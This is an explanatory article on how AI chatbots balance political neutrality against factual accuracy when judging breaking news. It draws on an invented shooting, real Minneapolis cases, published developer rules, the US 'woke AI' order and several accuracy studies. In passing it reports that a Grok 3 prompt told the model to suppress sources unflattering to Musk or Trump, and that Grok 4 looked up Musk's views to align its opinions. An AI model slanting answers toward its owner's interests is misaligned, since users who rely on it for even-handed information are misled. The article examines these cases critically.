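# Political Neutrality and Factual Verdicts on Breaking News in AI Chatbots

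## Opinions, settled facts and disputed facts about new events

Leading developers want AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to get the facts right about politics without pushing opinions. These aims are compatible on most political subjects. For example, a chatbot can give the current rate of a tax and decline to say whether it is too high. The aims are harder to reconcile when the news is a few hours old and the parties disagree about what happened, because almost any statement of fact then helps one side, and declining to make one sometimes does too.

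### Four questions about an invented shooting

Take an invented case. At six in the evening, in a mid-sized American city, a federal officer shoots and kills a man during an arrest outside an apartment building. Two bystanders film it. The video from behind the officer shows the man turn and raise his right arm with something dark in his hand, and the shot follows within a second. The video from a window across the street shows the man's face and the officer stepping back, but a parked van hides the hand. By eight o'clock the officer's department has announced that the man pointed a pistol. The mayor, who belongs to the party opposed to the federal government, tells reporters it was a phone. At ten a user opens a chatbot and asks:

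1. What does the video show?
2. What have officials said?
3. What did the officer intend?
4. Was the shooting justified?

The video's contents are a matter of observation. A careful answer describes only the raised arm, the dark object, the shot and the van in the way. It doesn't mention a pistol or a phone, because no frame shows which the object was.

A sentence that attributes a claim to officials, such as "The department says the man pointed a pistol," is true if the department said so, whether or not there was a pistol. That makes it safe to write on the first evening, though a hurried reader may remember the pistol and forget who made the claim.

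Observers can only infer the officer's intention from the officer's position, words and later testimony, and the answer may never be clear. At ten that evening, they also have to infer what the man was holding, but that question has a definite answer. The object, a pistol or a phone, is in an evidence bag, and one photograph could show which it is.

Whether a shooting was justified is a value judgement, but it depends partly on facts and professional rules. Someone who thinks officers may shoot at anybody who points a gun still needs to know whether there was a gun. After a shooting in Minneapolis in January 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that policing experts thought some of the officer's choices defied practices nearly every agency had followed for decades. Experts can check whether an officer departed from accepted practice, but evidence can't settle how much departure a society should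 forgive.

Observing and inferring are harder to separate than this suggests. Kahan, Hoffman and Braman (2009), in *Whose Eyes are You Going to Believe?*, showed about 1,350 Americans a police video of a car chase in Georgia, which ended when an officer rammed the fleeing driver's car and the driver broke his neck. Eight of the nine US Supreme Court justices had thought the video so clear that no reasonable jury could believe the driver's account, and the Court had posted it online for anyone to check. Most viewers agreed with the Court. But liberals, Democrats and African Americans, among others, leaned towards the driver's version, and viewers with egalitarian values tended to see less danger in his flight and to blame the police more. Viewers have to infer danger and blame from the footage, whereas they can see directly that a light is red. Yet the justices treated the danger as simply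 visible. A chatbot makes the same mistake when it writes "the video shows the man threatening the officer". If it has only written accounts of a video, those accounts already mix such inferences with what the video shows.

Neutrality training, meaning any training or standing instruction meant to stop a model from favouring a political side, clearly covers only the question about justification. In the October 2025 version of its rules for model behaviour, OpenAI (2025) tells its models to answer factual questions from reliable evidence and to give context on most moral questions without taking a stance. Its example of a factual question is whether the Earth is flat, which doesn't show how a model should answer the question about the pistol. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic wants its model Claude to be factually accurate, to generally avoid unsolicited political opinions, and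 to try to represent several perspectives where there is "a lack of empirical or moral consensus". The word "empirical" could cover the question about the pistol, but it could equally cover a question that the evidence settled long ago and whose answer many people dislike, and the two call for very different replies.

### Why the first hours are different

The Minneapolis case that Fortune's experts discussed closely resembles the invented one. On 7 January 2026 Jonathan Ross, an officer of the immigration agency ICE, shot and killed Renee Good, 37, in her car. The next day, the Irish Times's *Minneapolis shooting* (2026) reported the undisputed facts: the car reversed and then moved forward, an agent stood close to it, and the agent fired. People already disagreed along party lines about whether the car hit him and whether he was standing in front of it. President Trump said that Good "ran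 over the ICE officer", and the homeland security secretary called her conduct domestic terrorism. Local leaders called the shooting unjustified. Quillette's *When Narrative Outpaces Evidence* (2026), an opinion piece, says both accounts became fixed within hours, while the evidence was still fragmentary.

More footage helped answer some of these questions. A frame-by-frame analysis in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found that the car did move towards the agent as he stood in front of it, which supports part of the official account. It also found that he got out of the way and fired at least two of his three shots from the side, which is hard to reconcile with the rest. An analysis of the available visuals in Reuters' *New video of Renee Good's fatal encounter with ICE agent in Minneapolis* found that the car was moving past him even when he fired the first shot. Bystanders had filmed the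 shooting from several angles, and on 9 January a further 47-second recording from the agent's own phone came out. Vice President Vance said that it cleared him, but the Broome Advertiser reported that it does not show whether the car touched him. A single "true" or "false" verdict on the government's account would have been wrong on any of those days, because the account contained several claims and the evidence bore on each of them differently.

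Evidence can also exist for weeks before the public sees it. On 14 January, again in Minneapolis, an ICE agent shot a Venezuelan man, Julio Sosa-Celis, in the leg. Federal investigators said Sosa-Celis had beaten the agent with a broom and a snow shovel, and prosecutors charged him and his roommate. According to Axios' *New video contradicts ICE's original story about North Minneapolis shooting* (2026), the authorities had surveillance footage within hours, but prosecutors filed the charges without watching it. A month later, prosecutors dropped the charges after homeland security officials admitted that two agents' sworn testimony was "untruthful". The city released the footage on 6 April, almost twelve weeks after the shooting. It shows Sosa-Celis throwing the shovel into the snow and retreating before a short scuffle.

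A chatbot that repeated the federal account as fact on 14 January would have made an error in the government's favour, while one that flatly called the account false would have turned out right, but with little public evidence to support it. This single case can't establish how often early official accounts are wrong, but it shows why nobody can grade such answers for accuracy on the day they are given.

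### Disputes over values, settled facts and open facts

Political arguments about a shooting mix disputes that need different treatment. Some are about values, for instance whether federal officers should be making such arrests in the city at all. Two people can agree on everything both videos show and still disagree about that, and no later evidence will settle it. A chatbot that describes the positions without taking a side is not withholding any facts.

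Other disputes concern facts that the evidence has settled. In 2018 the Pew Research Center, in *Distinguishing Between Factual and Opinion Statements in the News*, asked 5,035 American adults to classify statements as factual or opinion. It counted a statement as factual if objective evidence could prove or disprove it, whether or not it was accurate. "President Barack Obama was born in the United States" is factual in this sense, and also true. 89% of Democrats classified it as factual, compared with 63% of Republicans. Democrats were more likely to misclassify the opinion that a $15 federal minimum wage is essential for the health of the economy, which 37% of them called factual, compared with 17% of Republicans. People who classified a factual statement as opinion mostly disagreed with it. A chatbot can therefore infer very little about the evidence from the fact that partisans disagree.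 Presenting two sides on Obama's birthplace, as would be suitable for the minimum wage, would be false balance, which means presenting two accounts as equally supported when the evidence favours one.

The claim that there was a pistol is a contested claim, meaning a factual claim on which political sides disagree and which the available evidence does not yet settle. It has a true answer, so it is a mistake to treat it as a matter of taste. But at ten in the evening nobody outside the investigation can give that answer with much confidence, so a chatbot should not respond as briskly as it would to a question about whether the Earth is flat. A verdict is a chatbot's statement that a contested claim is true, false or misleading. The claim also has a partisan direction, because it would help one side if it were true, in this case the department and the party that runs it.

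Contested claims are resolved when evidence settles them well enough for someone to score the earlier answers. Suppose the photograph from the evidence bag comes out after three weeks and shows a pistol, with ballistic and fingerprint reports to match. "Accounts differ on whether the man was armed" was a good answer on the first evening, but after the resolution it is false balance, even if many people still believe he was holding a phone.

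Users rarely separate these disputes. Pew's researchers set aside two statements as "borderline" because they combined fact and opinion, including one that voter fraud "has undermined the results of our elections". The amount of fraud is a factual matter, but "undermined" expresses a judgement. "Did the officer murder him?" also combines fact and judgement, and answering it in one word means taking a position on the law, the facts and the politics.

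### How a chatbot comes by its answer

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how developers build a chatbot in stages. In pretraining, they train a base model on enormous amounts of text and other data, from which it picks up language, general knowledge and, quite possibly, the slant of that text. Further training then shapes how the model replies. In one common method, people judge the model's outputs, and the training rewards the kind they prefer. At this stage, a developer can reward restraint on topics such as abortion or tax. The developer can also write a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's words. Changing the system prompt requires no retraining, so a developer can change how a chatbot handles political topics overnight.

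A model's training data stops at a date called the knowledge cutoff, and the model has learned nothing about later events. Without outside information, it may deny that an event happened instead of saying that it doesn't know. The Columbia Journalism Review recounts a test by *Wired* in which ChatGPT denied that US forces had seized the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro, hours after they had done so. The remedy is retrieval, in which the system searches the web or another store of documents and gives the results to the model before it answers. Retrieval makes a verdict on tonight's shooting possible, but the verdict then depends on which pages the search returns, and on the first evening many of them will repeat either the department's account or the mayor's.

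A chatbot can also refuse, either by declining to answer or by declining to take a position. Landymore's *Leading AI Chatbots Stumped When Asked About Biden’s Decision to Drop Out* reports that in July 2024 Google's Gemini answered questions about elections and political figures with a stock reply that it could not help. Such a refusal cannot get a fact wrong, but it is not obviously neutral, because it can leave a false official account unchallenged.

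Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that prove correct. If a chatbot gives 90% confidence to a hundred claims and seventy of them hold up, it is overconfident by 20 points. Researchers often sort answers into bands by confidence, take the gap between confidence and accuracy in each band, and average the gaps with more weight on the fuller bands:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

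Here n_b is the number of answers in band b and N is the total. A perfectly calibrated model has an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero.

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, computed this figure for six openly available models before and after the later stage of training, using multiple-choice exam questions. In the form that users encounter, the trained models averaged about 73% accuracy, compared with 68% for the base models, but their average calibration error rose from about 6 points to 22. The models were also more confident in an answer when the text presented it as their own rather than the user's, by 16 to 27 points on average depending on how the researchers asked. The study used questions with fixed answers and fairly small models without web search, and it did not separate the effects of neutrality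 training from those of other later training. Still, developers teach political restraint at the same stage that, in these models, made confidence a poorer guide to accuracy, which is an awkward combination when a claim is contested.

### Where a political lean could go

The displacement hypothesis holds that neutrality training moves bias from a chatbot's stated opinions into its factual answers and their framing, that is, the choice of words, order, emphasis, context and sources. A chatbot with this training might set out both views when asked whether the shooting was justified, without taking a side. But if the model picked up a lean in pretraining, that lean may still affect its factual answers. The chatbot might call the pistol claim false slightly too early, require more proof from the department than from the mayor, or put one side's witness in the first sentence and the other's in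 the last. Alternatively, the training might reduce bias in both opinions and factual answers, or leave factual answers unchanged.

*Polistemics* (2026) scored models on how well they handled questions about party positions. With full information, their scores were similar across German parties, between 94% and 99%. Gaps opened when the information was absent, vague or contradictory. In the worst case, with the information absent, the Chinese model Qwen scored 28 points lower on the left-wing party Die Linke than on the other parties. The gaps came mainly from how the models handled uncertainty and how faithfully they used their material, and the study's measure of impartiality contributed little. Breaking events also come with poor information, so similar gaps may appear there. But questions about party positions differ from questions about events such as shootings, and comparing parties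 does not show what neutrality training did to any model. The study therefore leaves open whether such training moves bias into factual answers.

The second difficulty is telling whether a chatbot has judged the evidence fairly or taken a side. If it writes at ten in the evening that there is no good evidence of a pistol, its answer would read the same whether it had weighed two poor videos and a press release correctly or sided with the mayor. A photograph that later shows a pistol would not settle which it did, because a fair judge could have reached the same conclusion from the earlier evidence.

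## What developers and governments tell models to do

A chatbot that declines to call the invented shooting justified is following written rules, many of which are public. Anthropic and OpenAI each publish a long document on how their models should behave. xAI, which makes Grok, has published system prompts. Since July 2025, the US government has also set conditions for the models its agencies buy. All four call for accuracy and nonpartisanship, but their rules give much less guidance on the claim about the pistol.

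How strongly a rule affects a model depends partly on whether the developer uses it in training or puts it in a system prompt, which involves no training. According to Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution*, the company uses its constitution at several stages of training, and Claude uses it to write synthetic training data. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) lists the political behaviour the company wants and explains that Anthropic requests all of it in the system prompt on Claude.ai, its own chat site, though the company warns that this isn't foolproof. Businesses that reach Claude through its programming interface don't have to follow the list, and the constitution also lets them turn off balanced perspectives, for example in an app for debate practice. Two people could therefore ask the same model about the same shooting and get answers under different rules.

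When Anthropic compared its models with rivals' models, it used public system prompts where it could. It ran Meta's Llama 4 with a system prompt and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro without one. For Gemini, the clearest evidence is its behaviour in tests.

### Opinions, and whether the shooting was justified

Anthropic wants Claude to give balanced information on political questions, avoid unsolicited opinions and prefer neutral words to politically loaded ones. On request, Claude should also make the best case for most viewpoints, in terms that people who hold them would recognise. If a user asks whether the shooting was justified, Claude should therefore give the rules on deadly force and the strongest arguments on each side, in words like "shot and killed" rather than "murdered" or "neutralised".

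Anthropic has also trained this restraint into its models since early 2024, well before the government's rules. It writes character traits in the first person, then uses reinforcement learning to reward responses that come closer to them. It has published seven traits that relate to politics. One is to discuss subjects such as abortion, gun control and immigration without taking sides. Another is to answer so that nobody could identify Claude as conservative or liberal. In a third, Claude considers it "not my place to push humans to challenge their perspectives". *Anthropic says its latest model scores a 94% political ‘even-handedness’ rating* (Roytburg, 2025) describes heavy political pressure on the company later, in late 2025, including an accusation from the White House's AI adviser that it was pushing liberal ideology.

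These traits suit the question about justification but fit factual questions less well, because the trait about seeming neither conservative nor liberal makes no exception for facts. Suppose this time that the photograph from the evidence bag shows a phone. A chatbot that reports this contradicts a federal department, and some users will think it sounds liberal. A reward for sounding like neither side could favour a vaguer answer, such as "questions remain about the object". Anthropic clearly doesn't intend this, since it also wants factual accuracy on every topic. But the published traits don't show which aim takes priority when training rewards both, and Anthropic calls the process experimental.

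OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the rulebook with the flat-Earth example, covers politics under "Seek the truth together". By default, models should give context without taking a stance, but they should say plainly that fundamental violations of human rights, such as genocide and slavery, are wrong. Someone who saw the shooting as an execution might think this exception applies. OpenAI probably means it for cases on which nearly everybody agrees, because elsewhere it reserves blunt moral answers for questions with no valid opposing view.

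OpenAI also treats refusing to discuss a polarising event as an agenda in itself, one that "implicitly endorses the status quo narrative". At ten in the evening, the department's account is the nearest thing to a status quo narrative. ChatGPT may therefore decline to say whether the officer was right, but it shouldn't decline to discuss the shooting. Users and outside developers can ask OpenAI's models for a one-sided answer, but OpenAI doesn't want outside developers to slant ChatGPT itself. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) also commits the company never to use system messages to deliberately compromise objectivity in ChatGPT.

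xAI has a rule for users who insist on a one-word answer. A copy of Grok 4's system prompt on GitHub, *GROK 4 NEW Jul 13 2025* (2025), covers subjective political questions that force a certain format or a partisan response. Grok may ignore those restrictions and pursue a "truth-seeking, non-partisan viewpoint". If a user demands a yes or no on whether the shooting was justified, Grok can reply with a paragraph. The wording still leaves it free to reach a view of its own.

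### Claims that the evidence has not settled

Anthropic tells Claude to represent several perspectives where empirical consensus is lacking. This gives a sensible result for the pistol on the first evening, but it is harder to apply once the photograph is out, because the rule doesn't specify whose consensus counts. If consensus means agreement among people who have examined the evidence, Claude should now report what the photograph shows, but if it means public agreement, Claude might present two accounts for years.

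The demand for accuracy favours the first reading, but Anthropic deliberately leaves the decision to Claude's judgement. In the constitution, Anthropic explains that it generally prefers good judgement to strict rules, even though judgement is less predictable and harder to evaluate. An outsider therefore has no precise rule against which to check Claude's answer about the pistol.

OpenAI goes into more detail. It wants its models to describe significant views fairly and to give each one attention in proportion to how widely it is accepted and how well the evidence supports it. Acceptance and evidence usually go together on settled questions, but they may not on the first evening of a news story, when the department's account could be leading every news site while resting on a single announcement.

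OpenAI also ranks the possible outcomes of answering under uncertainty. From best to worst, they are a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The ranking alone doesn't determine when a model should hedge. Suppose the five outcomes are worth 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2 points, and the model thinks the object was a phone with probability p. The average scores are then:

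- "It was probably a phone": p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1
- "It was a phone": 2p − 2(1 − p) = 4p − 2

The flat statement averages twice the score of the hedged one, so it scores higher whenever p is above one half, and hedging never helps. If a confident error loses 6 points instead of 2, the flat statement averages 8p − 6 and beats the hedge only when p is above 5/6, or about 83%. Both sets of points are consistent with OpenAI's ranking. OpenAI asks for more caution when an error could do serious harm, which supports the second set, but it gives no figures. An answer such as "neither video shows what he was holding" is also hard to place in the ranking, because it is right about the evidence but doesn't say what the object was.

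OpenAI tells its models to express doubt by default in ordinary phrases such as "I think", and to give percentages only when someone asks for them. This sounds natural in conversation but makes calibration harder to check, because a researcher has to decide what probability "I think" stands for.

OpenAI's closest example to the question about the officer's intention is a user asking why the Acme Company wants to acquire XYZ Corporation. A good answer gives the reported reasons, adds plausible ones as possibilities, and notes that neither company has confirmed anything. The rules prohibit both stating a motive as fact and replying only that it's all speculation. For the shooting, a chatbot could likewise explain that the department's account implies self-defence, that the officer may have mistaken a phone for a gun, and that he hasn't yet testified. Confirmation from Acme would count for a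 lot because Acme knows why it wants XYZ, but the officials who might confirm the officer's motive are on one side of the dispute.

Users often put an answer into the question. Before the facts are established, one might ask "Why did the officer shoot an unarmed man?" and another "Why is the mayor covering for a gunman?" OpenAI wants the facts in a reply to stay the same however the user phrases the question, so both users should get the same account of the evidence. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the 18 August 2026 revision of the Model Spec clarifies how models should handle false or unsupported premises.

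### Which sources to believe

A rule about sources can change a factual verdict without mentioning opinions. The clearest example is an early system prompt for Grok 3. VentureBeat's *xAI's new Grok 3 model criticized for blocking sources* reported that the prompt instructed the model to avoid sources unflattering to Elon Musk, xAI's founder, or Donald Trump. In a post that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog, xAI's Igor Babuschkin blamed an employee who had changed the prompt without asking anyone. With that instruction, Grok could have expressed no opinions and still given a lopsided answer about an event on which Trump had made claims, such as Renee Good's death.

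xAI changed its instructions again in July 2025. According to PolitiFact, over the 4 July holiday weekend the company told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased, and not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. Antisemitic posts by Grok followed, including some that invoked Hitler. The copy of Grok 4's prompt from 13 July has both instructions in altered form. Politically incorrect claims need "empirical evidence, rather than anecdotal claims", and the presumption of bias extends to users of X, Musk's social network.

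The demand for empirical evidence would help on the first evening, because it should stop Grok from declaring that the object was a pistol or that it was a phone. But the permission to be politically incorrect favors one side, because Americans mostly use the phrase for claims that offend the left, and the instruction doesn't similarly encourage claims that offend the right.

The presumption of bias is also uneven. It covers a reporter's reading of the video and a bystander's opinion on X, but it doesn't mention a department's press release. A model that followed it literally might demand more evidence from witnesses than from officials. It would then need more evidence to call the department's account false than to call the mayor's false. Some versions of the prompt partly correct for this by telling Grok to search for sources that represent all parties to a controversy, which would at least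 include the mayor's account.

Restraint about opinions can itself go wrong, as a fault in Grok 4 shows. According to xAI's explanation, quoted by Willison, when users asked "What do you think?", the model reasoned that as an AI it had no opinion, then searched for what Musk or xAI had said to align itself with the company. xAI added a line to the prompt requiring Grok's responses to stem from its "independent analysis". This is one company's account of one fault, and it concerns opinions rather than facts.

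Published prompts may also be incomplete. xAI blamed the antisemitic posts on a line about not being afraid to offend people who are politically correct, but Willison pointed out that this line doesn't appear in the company's published prompt history. Companies can also rewrite prompts overnight, so wording from July 2025 is weak evidence of Grok's prompt in late 2026.

### Models that the government buys

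In July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which limits federal agencies to language models that meet two principles. That December, the White House's Office of Management and Budget told agencies how to apply the principles in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), which sets out both in full.

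The first principle, truth-seeking, requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and "acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory". This comes closer to addressing the question of the pistol than anything in Anthropic's political rules. The information on the first evening is incomplete and contradictory, so a model that sided with the department or the mayor without acknowledging uncertainty would break the rule.

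However, the principle's effect depends on what counts as "reliable". An official who trusted the department and dismissed the mayor as a politician might see no contradiction to acknowledge. The principle doesn't give official statements special weight, but in this case the federal government employs the officer, buys the model and decides whether the model complies.

The second principle is ideological neutrality. Models must not "manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas", and developers must not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's outputs unless the user prompts them or can readily see them. An agency employee could therefore ask for the case against the officer and get it. The word "intentionally" matters for the displacement hypothesis because a lean that a model picked up from its training text, and that appears only in its factual answers, is not intentional.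 Such a lean might still break the broader ban on manipulated responses, but an agency would first have to detect it.

In *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, researchers at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, object that the order itself takes a side, since it counts concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism as ideological. If a user asked whether race had played a part in the shooting, a company worried about its contracts might want its model to leave out research on that subject.

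The order governs purchases, so it doesn't directly cover public chatbots. But companies that sell to both markets have a reason to apply one standard to both. Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025), a law firm's note to clients, advises vendors to review the new clauses to reduce the risk of losing contracts. Government Executive (2025) reported that OMB also wanted agencies to modify existing contracts, and gave them until 11 March 2026 to update their procurement policies. In May 2026 the Department of Energy's *Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a letter on acquisitions, repeated that agencies must put both principles into all new solicitations and orders for language models. The letter appears to be the latest public evidence that the order is in force, and it probably still is in December.

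The political passages in these texts don't discuss shootings, so the entries in this table are inferences from their wording.

| Rules | What does the video show? | What have officials said? | What did the officer intend? | Was the shooting justified? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Describe it accurately, in neutral terms | Report both accounts | Give several readings while consensus is lacking | Explain the main views and volunteer no opinion |
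| OpenAI | Describe it from the evidence | Attribute each account and weigh its support | Give reported and possible motives, and note what is unconfirmed | Give laws, norms and arguments, but no stance |
| xAI, July 2025 | Describe it, and distrust media commentary | Report them; no presumption of bias against officials | State a blunt conclusion only with empirical evidence | Seek a non-partisan view, whatever format the user demands |
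| OMB | Answer truthfully | Answer truthfully | Acknowledge uncertainty | Give no partisan judgement unless the user prompts one |

Telling a model to be accurate doesn't help if it mistakes an inference for an observation, as the justices did with the Georgia car chase. A model could make this mistake about the video, which looks like the easiest of the four. OpenAI also advises its models to leave out uncertain details that aren't essential, but a useful answer about the video has to mention the uncertain detail, which is the object in the man's hand.

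### How the rules show up in behaviour

The Brookings researchers also pressed seven chatbots for opinions by giving them two political quizzes. The Political Compass Test asks how far the respondent agrees with 62 statements, on subjects from globalisation to abortion, and Pew's typology quiz has 16 questions. The researchers put each question in a new chat, collected three responses and used the most frequent one. If a chatbot declined to answer, they told it to choose one of the options, up to five times.

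Most of the chatbots answered after one or two reminders. Gemini kept refusing, saying that an AI has no political beliefs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused far more often than its predecessor, Sonnet 4, which had regularly answered while adding context about the debate. When Sonnet 4.5 did choose, it sometimes described the choice as arbitrary. Similarly, in a sample reply in OpenAI's rulebook, the model flips an imaginary coin when a user insists that it pick a side.

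Claude's refusals are consistent with the traits Anthropic trained, but those traits can't fully explain them, because Anthropic was already using them when it trained Sonnet 4, which answered. The researchers suspected, without direct evidence, that Anthropic had added safeguards to Sonnet 4.5. The refusals were also specific to questions about the model's own preferences. Sonnet 4.5 rarely refused in Anthropic's test, which asks for help with political tasks.

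Naming the parties made nearly all the chatbots more careful. When asked in Pew's quiz to rate Democrats and Republicans from 0 to 100, almost every one gave both parties 50 or didn't answer. The exception was Arya, a chatbot from the conservative social network Gab. It gave Democrats 20 and Republicans 70. Yet the mainstream chatbots that answered the other questions mostly scored left of centre, so a model can evidently treat the parties alike when they are named and still favour one side's positions.

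Grok's results show how hard it is to adjust a model's politics. In July 2025 Musk promised to fix an answer in which Grok had named misinformation as the biggest threat to Western civilisation, and a new version the next day named low birth rates instead. Grok had moved to the right on the Political Compass Test since earlier testing, but Pew's quiz still classed it as an "establishment liberal". The changes may have affected only some subjects, or the quizzes may be poor measures; the researchers call them an imperfect proxy. Neither quiz tests verdicts on recent events, so even Gemini's consistent refusals don't show how it would handle a question about the pistol.

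Truth Search, the chatbot on Trump's platform Truth Social, runs on Perplexity, a search-based answer engine. It cited only a handful of outlets, all of them conservative and often barely relevant. Its quiz answers still came out on the left, so whatever Truth Social did to the citations had not made the answers conservative.

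## How a chatbot reaches a verdict on an unfolding event

The user who asks about the invented shooting at ten in the evening will probably type "Was he armed?" To answer, a chatbot has to interpret the question and its assumptions, decide whether to search the web, choose sources, reconcile them, decide whether to commit to a verdict, and word the reply. The steps overlap, since a model may search, read and search again. Developers also disclose little about the search systems behind their chatbots. Considering the steps separately is still useful because a model can do one well and the next badly.

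### How accurate the whole process is

In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), a mostly Stanford team, tested the whole process on same-day news. On each of 14 days in February 2026, they collected the top fifteen stories from each of six BBC News services: US & Canada, Arabic, Afrique (in French), Hindi, Russian and Turkish. Google's Gemini 3 Flash turned the stories into 2,100 multiple-choice questions. Each had four wrong options that imitated common mistakes, such as a slightly different number or a quotation attributed to the wrong speaker. One question asked which city hosted the second round of US-brokered peace talks between Ukraine and Russia. Six chatbots with web search answered all the questions, usually within a day of the story's publication.

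Gemini 3 Flash got 95.6% right, and three other chatbots scored above 90%. GPT-5 scored 85.0%, and GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, scored 69.0%. On a comparable earlier test, the best systems had reached only the low 80s by 2024. Developers have since released newer models, which probably do better.

Real users don't get five answer options. On one day in April, the researchers asked the questions both with and without the options, and removing them lowered accuracy from about 87% to about 70%. The drop was 11 percentage points for Gemini 3 Pro and 22 for GPT-4o mini. Three language models graded the free answers, and all three agreed on about 95% of them.

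The test covers reported details and leaves out contested claims. The BBC had already published the answer to every question, so a model could get full marks by copying a detail from the BBC article or another with the same facts. No article had the answer about the pistol on the first evening, and the closest question the test could have included is what the department announced. A high score suggests that a chatbot can report what officials have said, but it is weak evidence that the chatbot can judge whether they are right. The main test also gave no credit for replying that nobody knows yet.

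Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* gives a very different figure, a 90% chance that a chatbot's answer about the US midterms is materially flawed. Forum AI's experts judged 12,542 responses from four chatbots and counted an answer as flawed if it had a factual error, a clear partisan lean or a citation to a foreign state-controlled outlet. Both results could be right, because one detail in an answer can be correct while something else in it is wrong. But Forum AI's figure combines all three kinds of flaw, so it doesn't show how many answers contained false statements.

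### Reading the question

A chatbot that answers "Why did the officer shoot an unarmed man?" without challenging the premise has accepted a verdict on the contested claim.

To test this step, Suzgun and colleagues changed one fact in questions about real stories from the US & Canada service. For example, the BBC had reported a finding by the Center for Progressive Reform that the White House had begun or completed 53% of the policies in Project 2025, a conservative plan for government. The altered question attributed the finding to the Heritage Foundation. The researchers also added a sixth option to each question, "Insufficient information to answer". Four chatbots scored between 19% and 70% on the altered questions, compared with between 88% and 96% on ordinary questions from the same service.

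| Chatbot | Ordinary questions, all six services | Questions with a false premise | False premises it noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% | not tested | not tested |
| Grok 4 | 95.0% | 70% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% | 55% | 80% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4% | 46% | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% | 19% | 36% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.0% | not tested | not tested |

Noticing a false premise and answering correctly were partly separate skills. Claude noticed most of the false premises but often still chose a wrong option, while Grok often chose correctly without mentioning the error. The accuracy column is hard to interpret because the paper describes a correct response as recovering the true facts in one place and as abstaining in another. Some of the errors are also mild, such as attributing the correct figure of 53% to the Heritage Foundation instead of the organisation that found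 it. The column for noticed premises is more useful, because a chatbot that flags a false premise at least warns the user.

Chatbots did better with well-known propaganda. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), journalists worked with NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and tracks false claims. They took 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran and wrote two questions about each, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. In mid-July 2026, they asked six chatbots with web access these questions. When asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic Ukrainian monastery, which Russia had actually shelled, every chatbot rejected the premise. Across all questions, the chatbots debunked the false stories about three-quarters of the time.

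The better result is probably partly due to what was available online. NewsGuard had already investigated all 15 stories, and other outlets had covered many of the events, but nobody had published corrections of the mistakes the Stanford team had just invented. A premise about the pistol is more like the invented mistakes, because on the first evening there is no correction to find.

### Deciding whether to search

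A model that doesn't search has to answer from its training, which ended before the shooting. Suzgun and colleagues turned search off and repeated the US & Canada questions. Accuracy fell by 31 to 46 percentage points, to between 51% and 61%, where random guessing would have scored 20%. Grok 4's errors rose from about one to about twelve out of 25 questions a day.

The models still got more than half right, which is also a problem because a correct guess reads just like a fact the model has looked up. Models can often guess the news because most of it is a new development in a familiar story. In the invented case, a model's training text contains many earlier police shootings, with many official statements about guns. The model could draw on these to produce a fluent account of the evening that has nothing to do with the man outside the apartment building. ChatGPT failed in a similar way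 when it denied that US forces had seized Maduro, though its answer was less plausible.

### Choosing sources

Most errors in the BBC study happened during retrieval. Three language models sorted the 1,497 errors by cause, and a majority vote decided most cases. In 38.8% of the errors, the chatbot found nothing relevant enough. In another 32.7%, it found a source on the right topic but with different details. For instance, BBC Hindi had reported that Indians make up 7% of the world's merchant mariners, but chatbots found English pages that gave 10–12% and answered from those. Only 3.3% of errors came from misreading the correct source. The exact shares are uncertain because all three models chose the same cause for just over half of the errors. GPT-4o mini made roughly 43% of all the errors, so the breakdown may describe stronger models less well.

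The chatbots had particular trouble finding local news. Accuracy on the Hindi questions was 79%, compared with 89–91% for the other services, and chatbots answering in Hindi cited English Wikipedia more than any Hindi news outlet. The mix of topics explains part of the gap, and the researchers may have widened it by sending their queries from American servers. Chatbots could also miss local reporting on a shooting in a mid-sized American city, where a small local paper may have the only interview with a bystander while every national site carries the police department's announcement.

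Chatbots also draw on different parts of the web. Grok attributed its answers to the BBC 28.5% of the time, whereas Claude never did. Suzgun and colleagues think this probably reflects whether each company complies with the BBC's restrictions on automated copying as much as how well its chatbot searches. Two people who ask different chatbots the same question can therefore get verdicts based on different evidence, for reasons unrelated to politics or the event.

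Some sources hide their partisanship. In September 2026 NewsGuard's analysts published an audit in *Politico* of "pink slime" sites, which look like local newspapers but belong to political networks. They asked seven chatbots about the midterm campaign and collected 168 answers. Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?* (2026) quotes the finding that 48.2% of the answers cited at least one such site. The rate ranged from 29.2% for Grok to 70.8% for ChatGPT. In 7.7% of answers, these sites were the only sources cited in the text. Only one answer mentioned that a site was partisan.

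The analysts wrote their questions around candidates and issues that twelve of these sites had recently covered, so the share for ordinary election questions is probably lower. A citation to a partisan site doesn't make an answer false, but a user can't easily discount a source whose politics are hidden. The Alaska Navigator's connection to the Republican-aligned group One Nation came to light only through reporting by a real local paper, the Juneau Independent, according to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026).

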